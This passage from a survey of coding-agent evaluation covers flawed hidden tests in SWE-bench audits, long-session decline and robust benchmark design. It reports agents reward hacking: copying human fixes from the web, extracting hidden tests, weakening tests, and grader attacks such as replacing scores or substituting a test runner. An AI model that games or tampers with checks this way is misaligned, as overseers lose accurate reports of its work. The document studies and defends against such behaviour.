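Jin and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history is safer than using summaries or subagents, but their case against summaries is weak. Summaries should matter most when one conversation covers several bugs, yet in that setting agents using them scored less than a percentage point lower than agents with the full history. This result gives little support to the idea that compaction caused every summarised run in SWE-Marathon to fail, although the ChainSWE agents kept their 50 most recent messages and had much shorter sessions.

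Subagents did worse even with human fixes in place, largely because GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, the two smallest GPT models, fell from above 60% to below 40%. Those models may have had trouble instructing another agent, which is a different problem from forgetting earlier work.

### How the explanations for decline hold up

The largest effect in these experiments comes from defects in code the agent wrote earlier. As in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, this effect appears even when every task begins with a new conversation, so the agent's memory or mood isn't needed to explain it.

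An agent may also give its instructions less weight as text accumulates. The small effect of keeping the conversation in ChainSWE and the comparison of prompt sizes in ProgramDistill suggest that this is not the main cause of failure in sessions of moderate length. It may matter more in very long sessions, since fresh sessions had an advantage after 8 to 12 hours. But forgetting the instructions does not fully explain the behavior of the agent that checked only syntax highlighting, because whenever it stopped, a message repeated its instruction to keep comparing the programs on new inputs.

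That agent may have been imitating its own recent behaviour. The fresh agents had the same notes, including the unfinished item, but did not work only on that item. This suggests that something in the old conversation kept the resumed agent on one feature. In ChainSWE, by contrast, agents that could see their earlier failed attempts did no worse on average than agents that could not. Neither study tested whether an agent that has taken one shortcut is more likely to take another.

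These studies also don't show whether repeated failure makes agents check less. Thrashing agents failed repeatedly and kept editing, but the researchers did not measure whether the agents' tests became weaker or whether the agents turned to shortcuts. Kim, Kim and colleagues found attempts to get the missing code from outside the task in 7.2% of runs, but sorted them by model and method rather than by what had happened earlier in the run.

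GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 32 minutes with more than three hours left. The researchers had set no deadline in its instructions, so it probably wasn't hurrying to finish before a limit. In their longer runs, Lyu and colleagues told agents how much time remained, but they did not give agents with the same history different amounts of time, so the effect of an approaching limit on checking is still unmeasured.

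Harder tasks cause failures in some settings but not in others. ProgramDistill's larger tasks were harder at similar prompt sizes, and bugs in WitnessGym were harder to expose when they involved more functions. In ChainSWE, the later bugs were slightly easier than the first when the earlier fixes were correct, yet agents solved fewer of them after working on their own code.

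## Audits of hidden test suites

Most of the studies so far count a program as correct if it passes the hidden tests. But in benchmarks such as SWE-bench, contributors wrote those tests to check their own fixes, not other people's. Audits have found that some tests accept wrong programs and others reject correct ones, so a published score can be too high or too low.

### Four ways for a score to be wrong

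A wrong program can pass a hidden test. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which needs it as text. The human fix converts the password to text first. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 agent-written patches (sets of code changes) that skip this step. They all pass because the hidden tests only use passwords that are already text.

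A hidden test can also reject a correct program. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to make class diagrams show the types a programmer has declared. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. That name does not appear in the issue describing the task. OpenAI points out that a program can therefore draw the diagrams correctly and still fail.

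Sometimes the task description leaves out a whole requirement. For example, one SymPy task describes a single bug, in which a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The human contributor fixed that bug and two others in the same pull request, and the hidden tests check all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug but fail the tests for the other two.

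Finally, the agent may be able to obtain the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a run in which an agent found a web page showing a task's hidden tests and the human fix.

Weak tests and available answers raise scores, while strict tests and missing requirements lower them. It isn't always obvious which kind of flaw a task has. Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the Django issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some developers might consider a test that uses one unfair and the 25 patches acceptable.

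### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It chose the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass:

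- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one particular fix.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which o3 did not solve consistently. Such tasks will include an unusually large share of tests that reject correct programs, because those tests make models fail. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That would be the overall rate if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, but OpenAI did not audit them. Because o3 solved those tasks consistently, their tests must accept at least some programs, though they may also accept wrong ones.

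A model that has memorized the human fix can pass a test that would be unfair to anyone else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a new Django option, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI got much of its evidence of memorised fixes by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task across 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the fix, so a judge model checked that it had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of memorisation.

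### Strict tests across all 500 tasks

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) searched all of SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and hidden tests, but not the human fix. They asked both models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task only if both answered no.

Aggarwal and Hu first tried this method on tasks from earlier audits. The two models flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict. They also flagged 4% of a set of tasks that reviewers had cleared and nearly every leading agent had solved. These were all clear cases, so the models may be less accurate on borderline ones.

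In the full benchmark, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The top 30 submissions to the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu tested the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any test requirement that the description didn't specify. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the human fix. They then took 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour and reran them on the new tests, where 61% passed.

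Loosening any test lets more programs pass, whether or not the test was unfair. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. This let 29% of the failed patches pass, and most of these were from five tasks. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the failed patches passed. When the model was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it did so for all 79 tasks.

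The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct work. It doesn't show that 61% of the failed patches were correct, because some may have passed only because the loosened test no longer checked the part they got wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was also both a judge and the editor of the tests, so it could remove a requirement it had wrongly judged unfair. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits.

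### Weak tests and the risk of overcorrecting

Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong fixes. They had a language model write extra tests for the parts of the code that each human fix affects. The model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the original tests, followed by new tests to catch them. The method resembles the contest between two agents in *Test vs Mutant*, but they used it to strengthen a benchmark.

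The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original ones. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The tests also became stronger for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro. Agents' scores were much lower there, so a benchmark that is hard for agents does not necessarily have better tests.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an even higher rate of undeserved passes. Of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, 26.8% were counted as wrong because they failed a new test that the human fix passed. A model wrote the new tests to find differences between each patch and the human fix.

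But a patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong. The shop's issue, for instance, doesn't specify how to round exact halves, so a test that expects 51 cents for a fee of 50.5 cents would reject a reasonable program that returns 50.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues report that they inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found that 53 had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the human fix. They revised or removed those tests, but others may remain.

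On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests lowered the scores of 30 leading submissions by an average of 14.6 points, while the looser tests would raise scores by up to 12 points. All 30 submissions changed rank with the stronger tests, and 28 of 30 did with the looser ones. The order of the leaderboard therefore depends on how strict the tests are, and the two corrections would not cancel out for every agent.

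### About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, which require larger fixes than those in SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made five months earlier. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

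OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined each task's description, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. This flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways:

- Codex-based agents inspected the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

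The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests that barely checked the requested feature, and task descriptions that omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. They disagreed most about weak tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter flagged, so they can't show how many flawed tasks it missed or how often the reviewers would have called a sound task broken. The engineers formed a first opinion on their own but could then consult the filter's analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent. OpenAI also sells models that compete on this benchmark, and no outside group appears to have repeated the review with its own engineers.

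Some outside evidence suggests that flaws are widespread, although it doesn't measure quite the same thing. Another research group published a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the group collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. It revised 75 of those because the tests required particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task did not specify.

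Aggarwal and Hu also applied their own method to SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 258 tasks (35%) for having tests that are too strict. They flag a task if its tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if few developers would write that fix, so an agent can still pass many flagged tasks.

The audit had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so it could not measure how often its judges wrongly flagged sound tasks there. The estimated share of overly strict tasks depends heavily on that rate. The judges caught 78% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be too strict. If they also wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks, as on SWE-bench Verified, about 42% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks would be too strict. If they wrongly flagged 20%, the share would be about 26%.

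Datacurve, which publishes a competitor to SWE-Bench Pro called DeepSWE, had a language model judge agents' work on 30 random tasks from each benchmark. VentureBeat reports that, by this estimate, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong programs 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The sample is small, and Datacurve benefits from the comparison.

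### Scores without access to the answers

Even perfect tests can't measure programming ability if the agent looks up the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Jain, writing for the company Cursor, measured how much such access raises scores. In the standard runs, agents could search the web and the project's history. For the strict runs, Cursor removed the history and blocked network access, except for downloads of software packages. It used two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages:

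| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

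The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored about three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard runs and more than four points lower in the strict ones.

Cursor also used a model to review the records of all 731 standard runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones in which Claude retrieved the fix, usually from the web. Those runs cover about 55% of all tasks, but the score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor blocked access. If the classifications are right, Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the answer, so the number of lookups greatly overstates how much they raised the score.

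The strict runs may also understate ability, since they block online documentation that a programmer could legitimately use. They can't remove fixes that a model memorised in training. Cursor used copies of the tasks that predate a change to SWE-bench that removes the later history, so agents may find fewer answers in newer copies. Agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so the size of the drop depends partly on the instructions.

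Cursor sells a coding agent and has its own benchmark based on private code, which gives it a reason to criticise public benchmarks. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, so the results don't obviously favour the company.

### Benchmarks that agents could manipulate

A more basic weakness of some benchmarks is that an agent could change the reported result. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. It tried to get the highest score without solving any tasks. It could study the benchmark's code in advance, but its exploits could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

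The table gives the main weaknesses that the tool exploited in ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Grader trusts results that the agent can influence |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Agent and grader not properly separated; grader trusts results that the agent can influence |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Same two weaknesses as SWE-Bench Pro |
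| MLE-Bench | Machine learning | 75 | Answers within the agent's reach; gaps in the scoring logic |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Agent and grader not properly separated |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Agent and grader not properly separated |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Grader trusts results that the agent can influence |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 | Answers within the agent's reach; weak text matching |
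| NetArena | Network navigation | 5,030 | Grader runs code supplied by the agent |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 903 | Grader runs code supplied by the agent |

BenchJack earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, where its exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Poor separation between agent and grader was one of the less common flaws, but a single case could compromise the whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the weaknesses and then ran BenchJack again. On six of the ten benchmarks, the repairs did not halve the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit, because the underlying design had not changed.

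These results show what an agent could do rather than what agents usually do. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is not evidence that the agent manipulated the grader. An evaluator would have to examine the agent's run or its submitted code to establish manipulation.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found tests that reject correct programs. The paper also mentions this audit, but wrongly describes it as finding tests that incorrect programs could pass.

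### Scoring an agent that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An evaluator that catches an agent cheating must still decide how to score the attempt.

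METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
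| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of these estimates as robust.

The same runs can give very different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those four attempts out.

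None of these rules reliably measures what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve the task, although Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have solved many of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks for which it looked up the fix. Counting it as success gives the model credit for an ability it has not shown. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating the model's time horizon.

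METR therefore relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might make the same model cheat less, which would bring the three estimates closer together.

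## Designing a robust coding evaluation

OpenAI's audits found flawed tasks after developers had spent months comparing models on them. An evaluator can look for the same flaws before using any agent's score. Suppose the shop wants to know whether an agent can build its whole billing program, with fees, discounts and refunds.

### Write the specification first

The specification has to define every result that the tests check. For the shop, that includes whether the discount applies before the fee and how to round exact half cents. If the specification omits either rule, a reasonable program can fail.

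*Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench, in which reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The paper's own benchmark has 69 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 requests on one growing program. Its instructions and tests both come from existing material so that they agree. For example, an agent that has to build an interpreter for the Lua programming language gets the official manual, and the grader runs the official Lua tests.

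A good task description defines the required behaviour without pointing to the repair. Small changes in the description can change the score completely. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent on generated tasks and adjusted the descriptions according to how often the agent succeeded. For one task, they changed the description but kept the code, the reference solution and the tests the same. The agent never succeeded when the description did not specify whether an interval included its endpoints. It succeeded half the time when the description specified this, and every time when the description named the faulty method and an input that made it crash.

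The evaluator should also link every requirement to at least one test. In FrogNano's best batch of training tasks, the tests covered an average of only 37.6% of the requirements the researchers extracted from the descriptions. The evaluator can use the same links to find tests that match no requirement.

Expert time is the main resource a robust coding evaluation requires. In Multi-Step SWE, engineers with at least five years of experience reviewed every task twice, once to check its design and once to compare its instructions with the finished grader.

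### Show feature tests and hide combined ones

*SWE-Marathon* lets agents see some tests in most tasks. It argues that engineers normally get feedback while they work, and that without it the instructions for a very long task might have to be unnaturally detailed. It leaves out visible tests only where the specification describes the required output explicitly enough for an agent to check its own work.

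The shop's evaluator could therefore show separate tests of fees, discounts and refunds. These tests should be read-only. In ImpossibleBench, read-only access reduced cheating while preserving most of the benefit of seeing the tests. However, an agent may stop working as soon as the visible tests pass. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an agent built a program that works out the layout of web pages. The program passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such elements, while 22 hidden tests did.

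Like SpecBench's, the hidden suite should include tests that combine features, such as a refund on a discounted sale. It should also include invalid inputs, because a program that accepts everything can pass any number of tests on valid ones. When an agent may have memorised the answers to a public test suite, Zeng and colleagues also grade it on altered versions with new expected results.

A second hidden set, of the same kind as the visible tests, makes the scores easier to interpret. If the shop's program passes 98% of the visible tests, 97% of the similar hidden ones and 60% of the hidden ones that combine features, its features probably don't work together. If it passes only 60% of the similar hidden tests, the agent has probably fitted its code to the visible ones. The evaluators then have to write two hidden suites and keep both secret.

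### Try the tests on known programs

SWE-Marathon's developers accept a task only if it meets three conditions:

- The instructions and the grader agree on which finished programs are acceptable.
- The reference solution passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.
- The task offers no shortcut, such as readable answers or a solution that the agent can find online.

Each proposed task goes through human review, automated checks and a check by a language model. The developers then try it on leading agents, typically in three runs, and read the logs to see whether each failure was the agent's fault or came from a problem such as an ambiguous instruction or a missing software package. Another agent searches for ways to pass without doing the work. If these steps reveal a fault, the developers repair the task and check it again. A person gives the final approval.

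Running the reference solution reveals tests that nobody can pass, and submitting nothing reveals whether the grader gives credit for no work. Both checks take little effort once the reference solution exists. It is also useful to remove one feature at a time from the reference solution and rerun the tests. If the shop's program still passes without refunds, no test checks refunds.

Evaluation designers should run the reference solution many times, because even rare false failures matter when a program has to pass every test. One SWE-Marathon task has 68,186 tests. If each test failed by accident once in 100,000 runs, independently of the others, a correct program would pass them all about half the time (0.99999^68,186 ≈ 51%).

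One reference solution can't reveal that a test is too narrow, since the test may have been written to fit it. The evaluator needs several correct programs that work in different ways. For the shop, one program might use integer arithmetic and another a decimal library, each with its own names for internal functions. If a test rejects 20% of correct programs, the chance of finding this fault is about 49% with three independent solutions and about 89% with ten.

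Extra solutions are easy to get for a fee function but not for a large system. The reference solution for the first step of one Multi-Step SWE task has about 37,000 lines. Zeng and colleagues reduce the need for extra solutions by testing programs almost entirely from the outside, through commands, network messages or files. They inspect the source code only to enforce rules stated in the instructions. Successful and failed pilot runs of large tasks can also provide a sample of different designs.

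### Protect the grader

A grader has to run code that the agent wrote, and that code may interfere with it. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders during development and added a protection whenever an attack worked:

| Weakness | What the attack achieved | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Graded code could change the result | A background process replaced the score | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
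| The agent could replace the test runner | A substitute reported that every test passed | The grader loads its own test runner first |
| Graded code could read the answers | A program passed 62 of 133 cases | Graded code has no permission to read expected outputs |
| The agent could use existing software | A wrapper ran a disguised copy of the official program | The grader scans every file the agent can write |
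| Timed tests repeated their inputs | Stored answers made an encryption function look 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution | Inputs change on every timed call |

The grader also runs in a separate container and rebuilds the program from its source code. Before calculating the score, it stops any process the agent left running. A step gets zero if the program doesn't build or if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, so an agent gains nothing by preventing tests from running.

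Blocking the network helps but is not enough. In 56 of the 69 tasks, agents could reach only the model itself. In SWE-Marathon, however, every run with exploit-like behaviour attacked something on the agent's own machine.

Protections take time to build and can penalise honest work. In one Multi-Step SWE task, for example, a median of 9% of the lines that agents added also appeared somewhere in the original library, but only 0.2% appeared in the corresponding file. Most of the matches were probably ordinary lines that any programmer might write, so a check for copied code that set a strict limit on matching lines would have flagged honest work.

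Protections also cover only weaknesses that someone has thought of. SWE-Marathon found and fixed 12 exploits before release and repeats the search as scaffolds change.

### Separate attempts from successful shortcuts

Someone has to review the runs, because the score doesn't show how the agent earned it. An agent that tries a shortcut, abandons it and fails gets the same score as one that failed honestly, and an agent whose shortcut works gets the same score as one that passed honestly.

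Kim, Shi and colleagues' review of FrogNano asks two separate questions about each suspicious action: whether the agent did it, and whether it could have changed the score. This distinction matters for test weakening because the SWE-bench grader replaces some test files and leaves others as the agent edited them. Applied to the shop, the rubric works like this:

| Agent's edit | Attempted weakening? | Could it raise the score? |
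|---|---|---|
| Widens the tolerance in a test file that the grader replaces | Yes | No |
| Widens the tolerance in a test file that the grader keeps | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects an expected fee from 99 to 100 while fixing the code | No | Not an illegitimate change |
| Adds a test that can't fail and presents it as proof | Recorded separately | Almost never |

To tell whether the agent weakened a test or legitimately updated it, the reviewer checks whether the reference solution satisfies the new assertion. If it does, and the assertion is still strict, the agent has probably adapted the test to the correct behaviour.

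The last row covers a real case from scikit-learn. An agent's test checked that every threshold was at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number. The agent probably meant "and" rather than "or". The rubric doesn't count such tests as reward hacking, since they may be honest mistakes, but it records them because they give false assurance.

Whether a test edit could have changed the score is a matter of judgement. An evaluator can get a firmer answer by restoring the original test files and rerunning the grader. If the submission no longer passes, it had passed because of the edit.

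FrogNano's inconsistent results show why reviewers should publish a label for every run. The paper says that none of the attempted shortcuts succeeded, but in its own worked example, the agent downloaded the human fix for a Django task, submitted the same code and passed, and the judge marked the shortcut as effective. An appendix also reports 31 confirmed cases in 2,499 runs, or 1.2%, while other passages give rates of 2.5% and 3.07%.

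Simple rules first selected 546 of the 2,499 runs, and language models judged only those. This saves money but leaves 1,953 runs unread. The evaluator should also read a random sample of these. Even if a sample of 100 contained no cheating, the true rate among the unread runs could plausibly be as high as 3%, or nearly 60 runs, about twice the 31 confirmed cases.

### Repeat runs and report separate scores

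*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A two-point lead based on one attempt per task is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

In Jarmak's own evaluation, for example, one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, mainly because it led by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and the lead on that task had disappeared.

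Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise, but they don't make a small set of tasks more representative. They also multiply the cost. A single long run in SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars, and running all its agents five times on every task costs tens of thousands.

Evaluators should say whether a score is the average success rate or the share of tasks solved at least once. In Multi-Step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. The average is the better guide for a user who will run the agent once.

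An evaluation should also report the visible and hidden scores in separate columns, alongside the number of passes that involved a shortcut. A single combined number would not distinguish a weak program from one that passed by a shortcut. The evaluation should state its scoring rule just as openly. Zeng and colleagues, for example, give no credit for an optimisation step unless the new code is faster than their reference solution. Of the optimisation steps that missed full credit, 88.2% produced correct output but were too slow.

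The results should also include a column for the agent's own verdict, because users often rely on it. In Multi-Step SWE, the grader failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning any shortcomings, compared with 65% of all steps. Steps with a confident report were therefore only slightly more likely to pass than steps overall.

### Grade the tests the agent writes

Scoring the agent's tests separately shows whether the agent can check its own work. The evaluator first runs these tests on the reference solution. A test that fails there is usually wrong, though it may instead be checking a detail that the specification left open.

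Running the agent's tests against a reference solution would catch an error that Zeng and colleagues found in a run by Qwen 3.8 Max. The agent was building a mail system and wrote a test that expected one command's arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its program to match the test, even though the specification in its workspace gave the correct order. The program passed the test, but the reference solution would have failed it.

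The evaluator then measures the mutation score of the valid tests, as TestSuiteBench does, by seeding faults in copies of the reference solution. The faults should cover combinations of features as well as simple arithmetic errors, and someone has to remove any that don't violate the specification.

Tests that call the agent's internal functions may not run on the reference solution, which may not have functions with the same names. The evaluator can require tests to use only the program's public interface. This makes scores comparable but excludes some useful tests, so the evaluator should report how many were excluded.

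To detect weakening during a run, the scaffold can save every version of each test file where the agent can't change it. The evaluator then scores successive versions on the same reference solution and faults. For the shop's fee test, the results might look like this:

| Change between versions | Valid before and after? | Seeded faults caught | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `== 100` to a tolerance of 5 cents | Yes, yes | 3 of 4 → 2 of 4 | Weakened |
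| `== 99` to `== 100` | No, yes | Not counted → 3 of 4 | Corrected |
| `== 100` to `== 99` | Yes, no | 3 of 4 → not counted | Broken |
| `== 100` moved into a helper function | Yes, yes | 3 of 4 → 3 of 4 | Reorganised |

Milanese and colleagues point out that changing or deleting a test requires understanding what it checks, whereas adding one is largely self-contained. The evaluator should therefore count edits and deletions separately from additions. The evaluator should also score the whole suite after each edit, because an agent may delete one test after moving its check to another. The trajectory shows whether an agent loosened a test just after seeing it fail. If it did, an innocent explanation is less likely.

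The evaluator can also record whether the agent ran its tests after its last edit to the code. In FrogNano's training runs, successful attempts were 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed attempts at the same task to include a test after the last edit, though this is only a correlation.

### An experiment on long sessions

The same scoring method could test whether an agent's checking weakens in long sessions. The evaluator needs a set of modules, each with a specification, correct code and about 20 seeded faults that the agent never sees. Every session ends with the same request, to write tests for the module and run them before finishing, and only what comes before that request changes.

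| Condition | What comes before the request | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 5,000 tokens of ordinary setup | Original |
| Unrelated text | 150,000 tokens from other projects | Original |
| Successful work | 150,000 tokens of tasks that passed | As that session left it |
| Repeated failures | 150,000 tokens of tasks that kept failing | As that session left it |
| Fresh session | Nothing | A copy of the files left by one of the two working sessions |

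The module must be identical everywhere and must not depend on code that the earlier work changed. Otherwise, differences in the code could look like differences in checking.

Comparing a long history of unrelated text with a short history shows the effect of length. Comparing each working session with a fresh session on the same files shows the effect of keeping the conversation. Suppose fresh sessions catch 70% of the faults in both repositories, while the agent that continues after success catches 68% and the one that continues after failure catches 60%. Keeping the conversation then lowers the detection rate by 2 points after success and 10 after failure, so the failures account for 8 of the 10 points.

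Fresh sessions are essential because the code left by earlier steps can also affect the result. In Multi-Step SWE, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. Zeng and colleagues can't yet say how much of this gap comes from accumulated errors and how much from differences in difficulty. To find out, they suggest starting some steps from the reference solution.

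The successful and failed histories should come from the same tasks, or the failed ones will contain harder work. FrogNano's developers adjusted many of their training tasks until the agent succeeded in about half its attempts, and similar tasks would supply both kinds of history. Matching the histories for length looks feasible, since passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same step in Multi-Step SWE were about equally long (median ratio 1.05). The agent must also see that it failed, because an agent that believes it succeeded has no reason to become discouraged or look for shortcuts.

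*ContextEcho* (2026) is a precedent for copying long sessions. It takes snapshots at several points in real coding sessions and asks the model the same questions at each one. It measures whether the model still behaves like its usual assistant persona, not how well it tests code. Changes often appeared by the earliest point measured and then persisted, instead of growing steadily. If a model's checking of its code changes in the same way, comparing 50,000 tokens with 150,000 might show no difference, so the short history has to be very short.

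Each condition needs more than one history, because a quirk of a single session could explain the result. Ideally, every module would have its own set. The main experiment should stay below the length at which the scaffold compacts the conversation, so that the effects of lost information aren't mistaken for effects of length. Later versions could add compaction, repeat the instruction to run tests, or tell the agent that little of its budget remains.

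### How many faults and modules

Suppose tests written after a short history catch 70% of the faults, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 60%. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If every fault were independent, the number needed in each condition would be approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 353

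The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%.

Faults in the same module are not independent, since a careless test suite will tend to miss several of them. If each module has 20 faults and the correlation between them is 0.2, the evaluator has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8. That gives about 1,695 faults, or 85 modules.

Adding more faults to each module barely reduces the number of modules needed. With 100 faults per module, the experiment would still need 74 modules, and no number of faults could bring the total below 71. New modules take more work to prepare than extra faults, but they add much more information.

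| Change to the plan | Modules needed, with 20 faults each |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 152 |
| Detect a fall from 70% to 65% | 330 |
| Test four comparisons and divide the 5% between them | 121 |

Measuring the extra effect of failure requires a larger sample because it compares two differences and so depends on four estimates. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about twice as many modules as the basic plan. But every module appears in every condition, so the evaluator can compare each module with itself, which should reduce the number needed if some modules are consistently harder to test than others.

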